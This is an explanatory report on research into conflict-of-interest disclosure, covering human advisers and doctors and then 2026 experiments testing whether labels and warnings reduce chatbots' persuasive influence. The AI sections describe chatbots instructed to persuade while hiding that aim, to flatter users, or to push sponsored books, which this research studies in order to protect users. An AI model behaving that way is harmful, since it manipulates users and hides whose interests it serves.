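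The adviser wrote a recommendation on a form, gave it to the advisee, a stranger, and watched her circle her choice. The form listed every prize, so she could see for herself which lottery was better.

Some advisers got a die roll of their own whatever the advisee chose. Nearly all of them recommended die A, and 93% of their advisees took it. The other advisers got a roll only if the advisee chose die B. The researchers told some of these advisers not to mention this incentive. The rest had to copy out a statement that they would get nothing if the advisee chose die A, so it was "in my interest that you choose die B".

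Most advisers with this conflict of interest recommended B, whether they disclosed the conflict (88%) or not (77%). But only 42% of advisees took B when the conflict was hidden, while 76% took it when the adviser disclosed the conflict. The difference in recommendations could account for a little of that gap. Among advisees whose adviser recommended B, 53% took it when the conflict was hidden and 81% when it was disclosed.

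These advisees trusted the advice less after a disclosure. Asked whether the adviser had put their interests first, they gave an average of 2.86 on a five-point scale, compared with 3.35 without a disclosure. They were also less pleased with their choice. But they felt more uncomfortable about turning the recommendation down (3.14 against 2.57) and reported a stronger wish to help the adviser (3.44 against 3.03). This combination of less trust and more pressure is called the burden of disclosure.

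When Sah and colleagues controlled for how much pressure advisees reported, the effect of disclosure shrank by nearly half and was no longer statistically significant. That is weak evidence by itself, because advisees reported the pressure after choosing, and someone who had just taken the worse lottery might look for an excuse. Later experiments in the series are more convincing because they varied the pressure directly. Fewer advisees took B when someone other than the adviser told them about the conflict, or when they could decide away from the adviser.

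The researchers also checked whether the effect would survive larger prizes and a more knowledgeable adviser.

| | Took the worse lottery, conflict hidden | Took the worse lottery, conflict disclosed |
|---|---|---|
| Original experiment | 42% | 76% |
| Larger prizes, up to $50 | 30% | 75% |
| One prize known only to the adviser | 55% | 82% |

With more at stake, advisees who knew nothing about the conflict became better at resisting the advice, but advisees who had heard the disclosure did not. In the last experiment, the secret prize was one Twix bar in lottery A and two in lottery B, so advisers could truthfully say that the prize was twice as good in B.

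Generosity alone does not seem to explain why these advisees followed the advice. In the pilot survey, people said they would pay about $30 for all six prizes in A and about $10.50 for all six in B, so a single roll, which wins one prize, was worth roughly $5 in A and $1.75 in B. An advisee who took B gave up a little over $3 on average and got the adviser a roll of either lottery, worth up to about $5. Many people might think that a reasonable kindness to a stranger. But disclosure did not make advisees like the adviser more, and it left them less happy with the outcome. They also helped him less often when they could decide in private, though he stood to gain just as much. Sah and colleagues compare their behaviour to that of someone who gives money to a beggar when asked but would have crossed the street to avoid him.

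### Two kinds of pressure

When an adviser says "I earn something if you choose B", the regulator intends this as a warning, but the advisee may hear a request for a favour. Sah and colleagues call this the panhandler effect, after the American word for a street beggar.

The same researchers later identified a different pressure, the fear of implying that the adviser is corrupt. *Insinuation Anxiety* (Sah, Loewenstein and Cain, 2019) gives the example of a patient who would rather stay on her current drug than join a clinical trial. Her doctor could normally think of many innocent reasons for this, but once he has told her that he earns a fee for each patient he refers, her refusal may look like an accusation.

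The pressure to help an adviser and the pressure not to seem distrustful should arise in different relationships. A used-car dealer who mentions that he needs one more sale to keep his job may win some sympathy, but few customers worry about seeming to distrust him. A customer buying from a close friend has much more reason to worry. Patients expect doctors to put them first, so they may feel little duty to raise a doctor's income, but they may still worry about insulting him.

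In three experiments, people imagined being patients and listened to a recording of a doctor's advice. The doctor either disclosed a personal interest or mentioned none. The table gives average ratings on five-point scales, first without the disclosure and then with it.

| What the doctor stood to gain | Participants | Worry about implying bias | Wish to help the doctor | Likelihood of following the advice |
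|---|---|---|---|---|
| A fee for referring the patient to a trial | 112 | 2.41 → 3.13 | not measured | 3.48 → 3.30 |
| Payment for a procedure | 785 | 2.28 → 2.73 | 3.10 → 2.70 | 3.73 → 3.14 |
| Help with his research career | 485 | 1.98 → 2.37 | 2.24 → 2.25 | 3.01 → 2.51 |

Worry about implying that the doctor was biased rose every time, while the wish to help the doctor fell or stayed the same, which is good evidence that the two feelings are separate. The size of the doctor's interest hardly mattered. In the research-career experiment, a milder disclosure, in which the doctor added that plenty of other patients could take part, raised the worry almost as much.

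The worry was not very strong, however. In the two larger experiments, the average answer was below the midpoint of the scale even after disclosure, so people tended to disagree that they would worry. Disclosure also made people say they were less likely to follow the advice. This drop was significant in two experiments but could have been due to chance in the first. For people who listened to a recording and imagined being the patient, the loss of trust had at least as strong an effect as the added pressure.

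*Insinuation Anxiety* suggests that people underestimate how uncomfortable it would be to refuse someone in person. Its last experiment tested this on a ferry between Connecticut and Long Island, where a man asked 253 passengers to complete a short survey for $5. He then offered them a choice between the $5 and a lottery that would pay between $0 and $10. He earned 50 cents each time someone chose the lottery.

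When the adviser gave no advice, 8% of passengers took the lottery. When he recommended it, 20% did, and when he also mentioned beforehand that he would get a small bonus, 42% did. To check that the longer conversation wasn't responsible, he told another group that the lottery carried some risk instead of mentioning his bonus, and 17% of them took it.

This is the clearest case outside the dice experiments of a disclosure making people more compliant. The lottery paid $4.72 on average, so a passenger who chose it gave up an average of 28 cents to win the man 50 cents, although the passengers knew neither figure. Almost all of the effect came from women, a difference the researchers hadn't predicted. Among women, 15% chose the lottery without the disclosure and 47% with it, compared with 32% and 29% among men. Because the only adviser was a man, the experiment can't show whether the difference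 reflects his sex, his apparent authority or something else. Women reported more of both kinds of pressure after the disclosure, so the result doesn't show which mattered more.

Both pressures depend on people caring about what the adviser gains or how he will feel. Anchoring doesn't require this, so it should affect people whether or not their adviser is human.

### When disclosure raises trust

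In these experiments people trusted the adviser less after a disclosure, even when they followed his advice. Sah, Malaviya and Thompson (2018), in *Conflict of interest disclosure as an expertise cue*, found the reverse among blog readers. In a field study and five experiments, people who read a post with a short, conspicuous notice about the blogger's conflict of interest trusted her more than people who read the same post without it. They also thought better of her recommendation and of the company that sponsored it.

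The readers apparently took the notice as a sign of expertise, which is understandable, since a company presumably wouldn't pay a blogger whose opinion nobody valued. The effect weakened when they stopped to think about the notice, but many probably hadn't thought about it at all. In one experiment, fewer than half of those who saw it could later recall what it said. Readers choosing an apartment or a coat are thinking about that choice, whereas people in the dice experiments had little to think about besides the disclosure.

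Some doctors disclose a professional leaning instead of a payment. Sah, Angela Fagerlin and Peter Ubel (2016) studied recordings of more than 250 consultations at hospitals for American veterans, in which men learned that they had localised prostate cancer. Surgery and radiation have similar survival rates for this disease, and surgeons tend to prefer surgery. Six months later, 71% of the men whose surgeon had admitted a bias towards surgery had chosen it, compared with 26% of the others.

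The two groups had not differed much in their preferences before the consultation, but surgeons may have been franker with men they thought were good candidates for an operation. A randomised experiment with about 450 men removed that possibility by showing them videos of an actor playing the surgeon. Of those who heard him admit his bias, 74% chose surgery, compared with 65% of those who didn't. This gap of 9 percentage points was much smaller than the 45-point gap in the hospitals, so much of the hospital difference probably had other causes. Still, the admission moved men towards the treatment it should have warned them about and increased their trust in the surgeon's expertise.

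The evidence that disclosure makes an adviser seem more honest is weaker. Cain mentions research in which company managers gained credibility, at least for a while, by releasing bad news about future earnings, but those managers were admitting something that hurt them. In the dice experiments, advisees rated advisers who disclosed a conflict as no more honest than those who hid one. In the experiment about the doctor's research career, people trusted a doctor more if he said he had nothing to gain, but they were no more likely to follow his advice. Admitting a conflict therefore seems to do little to make an adviser look honest unless it also shows that the adviser has resisted the temptation.

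### Rejecting good advice

In nearly all of this research, the advisee would have done better to ignore the adviser. Sah and Feiler (2020), in *Conflict of Interest Disclosure With High-Quality Advice*, asked what happens to an adviser who has a conflict of interest but gives good advice. Their six experiments, with 1,766 participants, mostly used written advice online so that nobody would feel pressure from an adviser's presence.

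In one experiment, 374 people chose between two lotteries with prizes worth $17 and $13 on average. The adviser always recommended the better one, and half the participants also read that he would receive a $10 bonus if they took it. The better lottery was therefore in his interest as well as theirs, and the participants who had complete information about the prizes could confirm that he was right. Of those who read about the bonus, 33% wanted a different adviser next time, compared with 14% of the others. They also took the better lottery less often (85% compared with 93%). Among participants with complete information, 13% of those who read about the bonus took the worse lottery, compared with 4% of those who didn't.

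Sah and Feiler's explanation is that people blame the adviser's character for the conflict. People wonder what sort of person gets into such a position, and they can't tell from the quality of the advice. In the second experiment, participants chose between a guaranteed sum and whatever share of $10 their adviser had set aside for them. Those who had read about his bonus would accept a guaranteed sum about 56 cents lower to avoid depending on him. Volunteering the information did not help advisers either. When they said "I would like you to know" about the bonus, rather than that they had to disclose it, 50% of participants wanted a different adviser, compared with 27% when there was no disclosure.

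The results changed when the adviser gave up his bonus to recommend the better lottery. 20% of participants wanted a new adviser after the disclosure and 19% without it. Sah and Feiler think that admiration for the sacrifice, which participants could learn about only from the disclosure, cancelled out suspicion of the conflict. When participants also learned that the adviser had no say in how his bonus worked, 7% wanted to replace him, compared with 18% after an ordinary disclosure. They also rated him as more trustworthy than did participants who had heard nothing about a bonus.

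The final experiment used a real case from an American emergency room. A father wanted a CT scan for his daughter after a minor car accident, and the doctor advised against it because of the radiation. People who imagined being the parent were more willing to listen to the doctor in future if he added that the hospital paid him for every scan.

The honest dealer in the antique-clock example lost out in the same way as Sah and Feiler's first advisers, because his customers marked down a price that was already correct. Most people in these experiments still took the good advice, and Sah and Feiler describe the effects as small to moderate. Disclosure made people less likely to take good advice online, whereas face to face in the research truck it made them more likely to take bad advice. Reading only one set of results would mislead readers about which error to worry about.

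### Patients and their doctors

Advisees in a laboratory meet a stranger, learn about a small reward and decide within minutes, whereas patients often know their doctor, rely on her knowledge and live with the consequences. Several studies have tested disclosure on real patients, but none reproduces the conditions of the dice experiments.

*Patient responses to physician disclosures of industry conflicts of interest* (Rose, Sah and colleagues, 2021) reports a randomised trial of 1,903 patients at a large American teaching hospital. All were due to see doctors who had each earned more than $20,000 from industry in the previous year. Some patients received an ordinary reminder letter, and others received one disclosing their doctor's financial ties. The trial's registry entry, Cleveland Clinic's *Physician Disclosures in the Real World of Conflicting Interests*, lists four versions of the disclosure,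 which explained the benefits of such ties, their risks, both or neither.

Patients who received the disclosure were no more likely to miss or cancel their appointment. Of the 1,276 eligible patients who attended, 867 completed a survey afterwards. The disclosure improved their knowledge of their doctor's ties but did not significantly change their trust in the doctor or the hospital. The explanations of risks and benefits made no difference.

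This counts against the idea, which Sah and Feiler's results might suggest, that disclosure badly damages the relationship between doctor and patient. Sah and Feiler had noted that patients might explain away a conflict in a long-standing doctor that would look bad in a stranger. But the trial provides little evidence about pressure to follow advice. The hospital sent the notice by post, so patients did not hear it from the doctor in person, and Rose and colleagues measured attendance, knowledge and trust but not which treatments patients accepted. They conclude that such letters inform patients but cannot be relied on to make them allow for bias in their decisions.

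In an earlier study with a similar design, Steven Pearson of Harvard Medical School and his colleagues sent half of about 8,000 patients in Boston and Los Angeles a letter explaining how their doctors were paid, and surveyed everyone three months later. According to HealthDay's *Financial Disclosure by Physicians Builds Patient Trust*, the odds that a patient understood the payment system were 2.3 times as high with the letter in Boston and 1.4 times as high in Los Angeles. Managed Care's *Physician disclosure strengthens patients’ trust* adds that nearly a quarter of patients who remembered the letter said it had increased their trust, and that neither city's letter reduced patients' trust that doctors would put them ahead of costs. Patients who remembered the letter may not be typical of those who received it, so the quarter may overstate its effect. The letters also described an ordinary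 pay system, which patients could easily see as no reflection on their own doctor.

Outside trials, most patients never see the disclosure. McCartney, Metsis and colleagues (2023), in *‘You feel like you’ve been duped’*, asked people in Britain, many of them health workers, to find the declared interests of one of 13 prominent health professionals. Of the 169 who reported finding anything, 61 found a relevant link and only 5 found everything, even with lenient marking. Participants also read about doctors who recommended an operation. They trusted the doctors less as the doctors' financial interests grew, and least when they discovered an interest that a doctor had concealed. A doctor who conceals an interest may therefore lose more trust than one who discloses it, but only if patients find out, which few could do.

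There is even less evidence about patients' actual decisions. Barry, Chan and colleagues (2013), in *Disclosing conflicts of interest in patient decision aids*, searched for studies of whether disclosing conflicts of interest in decision aids (leaflets, videos and websites that help patients choose a treatment) reduces biased choices. They scanned 874 titles and found no direct evidence. They still recommended prominent disclosure in plain language, but added that companies selling the treatments described should ideally not fund the aids.

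The research on prostate surgeons recorded what patients chose and suggests that the expertise effect can occur in a real clinic, although its only randomised evidence comes from men watching an actor. Anchoring has survived tests on professionals dealing with familiar material, so it probably affects patients too. The burden of disclosure is the hardest of these effects to generalise to patients. It might be weaker when health is at stake, because a patient who gives way has more to lose than a chocolate bar. It might also be stronger, because a patient has to face the same doctor again. *Insinuation Anxiety* cites a study in which people accepted more expensive dental treatment the longer they had known their dentist, which shows that a relationship can influence patients even without a disclosure. In a direct test, real doctors would disclose a conflict in person, and researchers would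 record whether their patients then accepted worse treatment. Such an experiment would raise obvious ethical problems, which is partly why the researchers ran theirs on a ferry.

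## Do labels and warnings reduce an AI's influence?

In experiments published in 2026, most notices about AI advisers did not work better than disclosures by human advisers. They should have if social pressure were the main reason disclosures fail, because nobody has to turn down a chatbot's advice face to face. Telling people that their adviser was an AI made no measurable difference to how far it changed their minds, and warning them that it might be biased often made none either. Two kinds of notice clearly reduced an AI's influence on opinions. Naming a political bias against the reader's own party reduced how far people changed their minds by about a quarter, and explaining what the chatbot had been instructed to make them believe, and how, reduced it by about half.

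In most of these experiments, people rate their support for a view, read or talk to an AI that argues for it, and rate their support again. The researchers randomly choose who sees a notice, then compare the average change in support between the groups.

### Identity labels

People tend to prefer news and health messages that they think a human wrote, which gave some reason to expect that labeling a message as AI-generated would make it less persuasive. Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects*. They gave 1,601 Americans a short AI-written message about one of four little-discussed policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. They had corrected the messages' factual errors by hand. Some participants read that an "expert AI model" had generated the message, others read that a human policy expert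 had written it, and the rest learned nothing about the author.

The messages moved people's views by an average of 9.74 points on a 0–100 scale. The shifts with the AI label and with no label differed by 0.11 points, and the data were compatible with a range from 1.73 points less persuasion to 1.96 points more. People found the message about a point less persuasive when they thought an AI wrote it than when they thought a human did, but that difference could also be due to chance.

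The wording limits what this result shows, because "expert" may have offset any distrust caused by "AI". The data also date from 2024. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2026) tested a plainer label in July 2026, the week before EU law began to require chatbot providers to tell people they are dealing with an AI. The 1,500 British participants each exchanged two to six messages with a chatbot, built on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra, that argued for one of 60 policies. Its instructions were to persuade people with facts and evidence without revealing that aim.

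One group saw an ordinary chat window. Another first had to spend at least ten seconds on a card with the EU's "AI generated" badge, and saw banners above and below the chat throughout. Support for the policy rose by 12.6 points without the label and 13.1 points with it.

A small experiment can miss a large effect, so failing to find a difference doesn't prove that there is none. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr therefore decided beforehand to treat any effect smaller than 3.7 points as practically nothing, and their data ruled out a larger one. After allowing for people's starting views, they estimated the label's effect at 0.06 points, with a margin of about 2 points either way. Of the experiments described here, this one gives the best evidence that a notice does almost nothing.

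The likely explanation is that the label told people what they already knew. Among participants who saw no label, 98% said they had been talking to an AI chatbot when the researchers asked, and 29.5% mistakenly remembered seeing a label.

But that can't explain the result for written messages. Of the people who received a message without a label, 39% thought a human had written it, 31% thought an AI had, and the rest were unsure. The label gave many readers new information, and most of them believed it, but they were still just as persuaded. Gallegos and colleagues suggest that arguments based on facts tend to persuade people regardless of who wrote them.

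Learning that something is AI-generated can matter more when its origin is part of the evidence. In the two experiments in *Labeling AI-generated media online*, labels on social media posts with AI-generated images lowered belief in the posts' main claims by 0.21 and 0.25 standard deviations. The labels probably had this effect because a photograph persuades people partly by seeming to show that something happened. An argument for paying student athletes doesn't depend on its author in the same way.

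### General warnings

Many chatbots display a permanent notice such as "ChatGPT can make mistakes. Check important info." A team led by researchers at Cornell University, including Mor Naaman, tested similar warnings on people writing with AI help. Across two experiments, 2,582 participants wrote short essays on questions such as whether the death penalty should be illegal. Some of them received autocomplete suggestions from an AI that the researchers had set to favour one side. When one participant typed "In my view," the AI offered to finish the sentence with an argument that the death penalty violates the Eighth Amendment.

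Warning people about an AI writing assistant's bias did not reduce its influence, whether the warning came before or after they wrote, according to the abstract of *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues*. Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues* reports that people who saw the biased suggestions ended up almost half a point closer to the AI's position, on a scale from 1 to 5, than people who did not. About three-quarters of those who had AI help called the suggestions "reasonable and balanced".

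The suggestions had more influence on people who wrote with the assistant than on people who read them as ordinary text, so part of the effect probably came from putting the AI's view into one's own essay. That can't explain the whole effect, because people who accepted none of the suggestions shifted too.

General warnings have worked in a different kind of task. Vicente and Matute (2026), in *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, asked people to imagine being clinicians and sort pictures of tissue samples into healthy and diseased using a simple rule. In one version, samples with more dark cells than light ones were diseased. Everyone first practised with feedback. An AI then recommended an answer for each of 60 samples, and it was always wrong about those in which dark cells outnumbered light ones by 60 to 40.

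In the second of three experiments, with 198 participants, half read that AI systems can reduce human error. The other half read the same sentence and a warning that such systems "are not infallible" and can be biased. People who saw the warning misclassified about 17% of the samples on which the AI was wrong, compared with about 30% for people who did not. The benefit lasted after the researchers switched off the AI and people sorted samples alone, with error rates of about 14% and 28%. In the third experiment, however, people who had both the warning and the AI still made more mistakes than people who worked without AI.

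The warning was as vague as the notices that chatbots carry, and it did not identify the samples the AI got wrong. But these participants could check the AI's answer by comparing the colours in the sample. Someone who reads a suggestion about the death penalty has no equivalent way to check it.

### Trust can fall without influence falling

Chatbots sometimes tell people what they want to hear, which is called sycophancy. Earlier experiments had found that people who discussed a personal conflict with a flattering AI became less willing to make peace. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026) tested whether a label would help. Each of their 2,610 participants discussed a dispute from their own life with a version of OpenAI's GPT-4o over eight turns. The researchers had instructed the model to treat whatever the participant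 had done as reasonable, justified and morally acceptable, which makes this the closest of these experiments to moral advice.

Everyone talked to the same chatbot, but the banner above the chat differed by group. One group saw no banner, and a second read only that the chatbot was an AI. A third also read that it "may agree with and validate you even when you are wrong". A fourth read all of this plus a sentence about the harm such behaviour does to relationships and well-being.

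The plain AI label again had no measurable effect. People warned about flattery trusted the chatbot less, by 0.11 to 0.18 standard deviations depending on the kind of trust, found it less objective, and were less inclined to use it again for similar questions. But the warnings did not reliably change how far people thought they were in the right, or how willing they were to apologise or make amends.

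Trust is an opinion about the adviser, and influence is a change in one's own opinion on the question, so a warning can affect one without the other. Trust and influence also changed differently in the dice experiments with human advisers. A company that tests a warning only by asking users whether they have become more sceptical could therefore wrongly conclude that it protects them.

Ibrahim and colleagues' evidence for a gap between trust and influence is weaker than their title suggests. They decided in advance to count a warning as ineffective only if the data ruled out an improvement of 0.15 standard deviations. They tested two flattery warnings on two outcomes, and only the effect of the fullest warning on willingness to make amends met that standard. The same warning lowered people's belief that they were in the right by an estimated 0.09 standard deviations, though the data are compatible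 with anything from a fall of 0.20 to a rise of 0.02. That estimate is close to the 0.11 fall in one measure of trust. The warnings may therefore have slightly reduced the chatbot's influence, but by what share is unknown, because nobody in the experiment talked to a chatbot that didn't flatter them.

For comparison, in DiGiuseppe and Robison's experiment on political persuasion, described below, warnings lowered general trust in AI chatbots by only 0.10 standard deviations but reduced the change in people's beliefs by more than twice that amount. The two experiments measured trust differently, so the figures are not strictly comparable, but they give little reason to think that warnings work by reducing trust.

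### Sponsor labels

A "Sponsored" label gives more information than a general warning because it identifies the items the adviser has a reason to push. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) tested such a label in an online bookshop, where 2,012 regular eBook readers each chose one book to receive from a catalogue of about 5,500. The researchers marked a random fifth of the books as sponsored, so someone who ignored sponsorship would pick a sponsored book about 20% of the time.

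On an ordinary search page that put sponsored books near the top, 22.4% of people chose one. With a chatbot that listed them first but described every book neutrally, 26.8% did. When the chatbot was told to persuade people to choose sponsored books, 61.2% did. Another group used the same chatbot after a warning that it would promote some products, with a "Sponsored" label beside each promoted book, and 55.5% of them chose one.

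The fall of 5.7 points was not statistically significant, but this doesn't mean the label is useless. Salvi and colleagues recruited about 400 people for each condition, enough to reliably detect a difference of roughly 10 points. Based on their margins of error, the label's true effect could be anything from a fall of about 12 points to a rise of 1. The comparison is also less reliable than one within a single experiment, because the people who saw no label took part in January 2026 and those who saw it took part in February.

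The label helped people notice the promotion. Salvi and colleagues had people name the books they thought were promoted, and scored each person on the share of those books that really were. Anyone who had noticed no bias scored zero. The average score was 17.9% without the label and 35.1% with it, which is still low for people who had just shopped among labelled books.

One likely reason is that the label covered only some of the persuasion. Salvi and colleagues analysed the chatbots' descriptions and found that people were most likely to choose a sponsored book when the chatbot added caveats to the other books or described them flatly. A "Sponsored" tag gives readers a reason to discount praise of the tagged book, but no reason to doubt the lukewarm descriptions of the others.

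The chatbots used nearly the same tactics with and without the label, so there was no sign that they exaggerated more to offset the label, as the human advisers with coin jars had. But they sometimes presented sponsorship as a mark of quality. Some blog readers also took sponsorship as a sign of quality when they saw that a company had paid the blogger.

After the experiment, the researchers explained what the chatbot had done and let people choose again between their book and a dollar. The share who kept the book fell by about 5 percentage points, both among people who had seen the labels and among those who hadn't. If the labels had already made the promotion clear, the explanation should have made less difference to people who had seen them.

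### Naming the direction of a bias

DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026), in *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, compared a general warning with one that named a direction of bias. Their participants were 2,144 Americans who each held at least one of six beliefs that most academic economists reject, such as that tax cuts pay for themselves. Each participant discussed one such belief with ChatGPT (GPT-4.1) for three rounds. The researchers had told the model to persuade people of the economists' view truthfully and without making up evidence.

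Before the conversation, a quarter of the participants saw no information about bias. Another quarter read that AI systems can have biases despite their developers' efforts and that the answers were "helpful tools rather than definitive sources of truth". In the remaining half, Republicans read that the model's training data leaned left, and Democrats read that it leaned right. Half of this group received a stronger version with facts about Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, and a photograph of him with a politician from the opposing party. Republicans learned of his donations to Democrats, and Democrats learned of his million-dollar gift to Donald Trump's inaugural fund.

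| Notice before the conversation | Average fall in the mistaken belief (0–4 scale) | Reduction in persuasion |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.20 | – |
| General: AI can be biased | about 1.17 | about 2%, not significant |
| Bias against the reader's party | 0.93 | 23% |
| The same, with facts about Altman | 0.86 | 28% |

The extra material about Altman added little to the warning's effect. Among people who had strongly held the mistaken belief, 34.4% abandoned it completely without a warning, compared with 22.1% after the heavier warning. The effect was no greater among strong partisans or people who were especially hostile to the other party.

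The direct comparison within one experiment supports the conclusion that naming the direction of the bias made the difference, but the general notice was also more reassuring. An earlier version of the paper, *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (2026), gives the notice's full wording, which describes the training data as diverse and the model as designed to give balanced answers. A reader could easily have come away more confident in the model than before. The result shows that this particular notice did little, but it doesn't establish how a blunter general warning would have done.

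The warnings also worked against the people who received them. The chatbot was arguing truthfully for the view of most experts, so the added resistance left people further from that view. A few of the six beliefs, such as that the government should balance its budget as a household does, mix fact with judgement, but most are mainly factual. Republicans and Democrats read opposite accounts of the same model's bias, and the researchers told them afterwards that research on the direction of such biases was inconclusive. They were in the same position as the honest dealer's customers. Anyone could use the same few sentences to discredit an accurate AI.

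### Stating the aim and the instructions

The third group in Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment saw the same card as the group with the AI label, but with much more information. In a highlighted box, participants read that the chatbot "is instructed to change your opinion", which position it would argue for, and that it had instructions not to admit this during the conversation. Below the box, they could read the first part of those instructions and an explanation that the chatbot would use facts, data and expert opinions to persuade. The banner during the chat repeated that the chatbot had instructions to change people's opinion.

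In the group that saw the notice, support for the policy rose by 6.3 points, half as much as in the other two groups. The chatbot had no information about which card each person had seen, so it could not adapt its arguments. The estimated effect was in the same direction for all 60 policies. The effect was probably larger for people who took the notice in. About 79% of the group could recall it afterwards, and Rauchfleisch and Jungherr estimate that it reduced the shift by 8.6 points among people who could recall it because they had seen it, compared with 6.7 points for the whole group.

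People in this group kept engaging with the chatbot. Everyone had to complete at least two rounds, but this group wrote slightly more messages than those who had seen no card (3.4 on average against 3.0). They were more aware that someone was trying to persuade them, looked harder for flaws in the arguments, and rated the chatbot as colder and more manipulative. They were barely angrier, and anger stayed near the bottom of the scale in every group. They also wanted stronger penalties for the campaign behind the chatbot, an effect the plain AI label did not have.

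The explicit notice only halved the chatbot's influence. People knew that a campaign had told the chatbot to change their minds on a particular policy, and their views still moved by 6 points. Some of that shift may be reasonable, because a biased speaker can give good reasons, and the chatbot tried to persuade people by offering facts.

The experiment doesn't show which part of the card mattered, because the stated aim, the method and the instruction to hide the aim all appeared together. The instruction to hide the aim might have put people on their guard more than the rest. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr also chose policies on which AI persuasion had worked well before, and they measured the effect of a single conversation. People might pay less attention to such a card after seeing it many times. In real life they might also close the window as soon as they saw it, which the experiment did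 not allow.

### Why these notices worked and others did not

The notices that worked may have done so because they gave people new information, identified the direction of the bias, gave people a motive to resist, or accompanied tasks in which people could resist. Each of these four explanations fits some of the results, but none fits them all by itself.

The AI label on a chatbot failed because it told people what they already knew, whereas the card told them about hidden instructions they could not have known about otherwise. But many readers did not know that a machine had written the messages about student athletes, and learning this did not affect them. The shoppers also learned something new, since their score for spotting the promotion doubled, yet most still chose a promoted book. So a notice probably has to tell people something new, but that is not enough.

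Knowing the direction of the bias seems to have mattered in the experiment on economic beliefs, but other disclosures that revealed the direction had no clear effect. The flattery warning told people that the chatbot might agree with them when they were wrong, and a "Sponsored" label shows exactly which choices the adviser is pushing. The directional warnings in Cain's experiment on general-knowledge questions also had no clear effect.

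Whether a label or warning gave people a motive to resist better distinguishes the ones that worked from the ones that failed. People had such a motive when they read that the AI leaned towards their political opponents, or that a campaign was secretly using it on them. Both groups argued back more. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr counted the participants who openly disagreed in the chat, with phrases such as "not convinced", and found 15.5% among those who had read the instructions and about 7% in the other groups. DiGiuseppe and Robison had another AI model compare pairs of transcripts, and it rated the people who had read the heavier warning as more argumentative.

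The flattered users had the opposite motive. They wanted to hear that they were in the right, and heeding the warning meant doubting what pleased them. The shoppers had little to lose, because the researchers had picked the sponsored books at random and there was no reason to expect them to be worse than the others. People who chose a sponsored book after active persuasion were no more likely than other shoppers to swap their book for a dollar.

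The evidence for this explanation is still indirect. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr measured how much people argued back only after measuring their opinions, so the arguing may not have caused the smaller shift. In the experiment on economic beliefs, the warnings did not work best on strong partisans, as they should have if partisan feeling were the motive. The two successful notices may have made people vigilant more than hostile, which would also fit the lack of anger.

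The kind of task matters because people who want to resist an AI's influence also need a way to do it. Even a vague warning worked for the tissue samples, which people could check by eye. Someone debating tax cuts with a chatbot can't check everything it writes, but she can recall counterexamples and ask awkward questions. Autocomplete gives her no argument to answer because it only finishes a sentence she has already begun. To resist flattery, she has to argue against herself. The topic can't be the explanation, because warnings failed for essays on the death penalty and worked for debates on rent control. The task can't be the whole explanation either, because the general notice did almost nothing in the same conversations about economics in which the party warnings worked.

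Taken together, the results suggest that a notice reduces an AI's influence when it gives people new information and a reason to be on guard, and when they have some way to test what they read. This hypothesis is based on a handful of experiments that also differed in their models, topics and participants, and no researcher has yet varied the conditions one at a time. Ibrahim and colleagues warned people that the flattering chatbot "may" validate them, but it had instructions to treat their conduct as justified whatever they had done. Showing people those instructions would be a good first step, because it would test whether an explicit statement of intent still works when the advice is welcome.

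### What carries over from human advisers

Anchoring is the effect most likely to carry over from human advisers to AI. It would explain why some writers shifted towards the AI's view without accepting its suggestions, and why warnings given after they had finished writing did not work. People sorting tissue samples also kept making the AI's mistakes when they no longer had its help, although they may have learned a wrong rule from it rather than anchored on its answers. None of these experiments was designed to test anchoring, so the evidence for it is only that the results look similar.

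People may also make an exception for their own case with AI, as patients do with their own doctor. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that users may accept that flattery works on other people but doubt that it works on them. The tendency to reject good advice after a warning more clearly extends to AI, since DiGiuseppe and Robison's participants did this.

The burden of disclosure shows no sign of carrying over to chatbots. People who learned of the chatbot's instructions were less persuaded and more willing to disagree with it openly, whereas disclosure in the research truck had made people more compliant. But the survey page, rather than the chatbot, told people about its instructions, and disclosure by a third party had weakened the burden in the dice experiments. A chatbot that itself explained what its maker stood to gain might cause some of the same awkwardness, particularly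 in people who have grown fond of it, but neither political experiment tested this.

To make the results comparable, the table divides the effect of each notice, where possible, by the shift that the AI produced without it. For the bookshop, the shift is the percentage of people who picked a sponsored book minus the 20% who would pick one by chance. The ranges are 95% confidence intervals.

| Notice | Experiment | Change in the AI's influence | Range |
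|---|---|---|---|
| Label: written by an "expert AI model" | Gallegos and colleagues | 1% more | 18% less to 20% more |
| Label: this chatbot is AI | Rauchfleisch and Jungherr | under 1% more | 19% less to 20% more |
| General warning, essay writing | *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users’ Attitudes on Societal Issues* | no reduction | – |
| General notice, economic beliefs | DiGiuseppe and Robison | 2% less | 17% less to 12% more |
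| General warning, checkable images | Vicente and Matute | errors on misleading samples fell from 30% to 17% | – |
| Warning of flattery | Ibrahim and colleagues | no reliable reduction | – |
| "Sponsored" label and warning | Salvi and colleagues | 14% less | 30% less to 3% more |
| Bias against the reader's party | DiGiuseppe and Robison | 23% less | 9% to 35% less |
| The same, with facts about Altman | DiGiuseppe and Robison | 28% less | 16% to 40% less |
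| Aim and instructions | Rauchfleisch and Jungherr | 54% less | 35% to 73% less |

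## Does a moral view steer less when the AI marks it as its own?

Nobody seems to have run the experiment that would settle this question, in which an AI gives some people a moral opinion, others the same opinion with a caveat such as "this is my view, and others disagree", and the rest a neutral answer. Related experiments suggest that the caveat would make only a modest difference. People follow moral advice from ChatGPT whether or not it comes with reasons, and people playing patients lean towards the treatment a doctor prefers even when the doctor also stresses that the choice depends on what matters to them. Some of this influence is harmless, however, because a moral view, unlike an adviser's commission, can be a good reason to change one's mind.

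### Views and biases

A broker's commission on a fund is no evidence that the fund is good, so his client should try to correct for its effect on his advice. A moral view calls for a different response. Suppose the woman who asked about charity has a friend who has read and thought a great deal about poverty, and who believes in giving away a tenth of one's income. The friend's belief may be some evidence that a tenth is about right, and the woman would lose that evidence if she corrected for the belief as she would for a commission.

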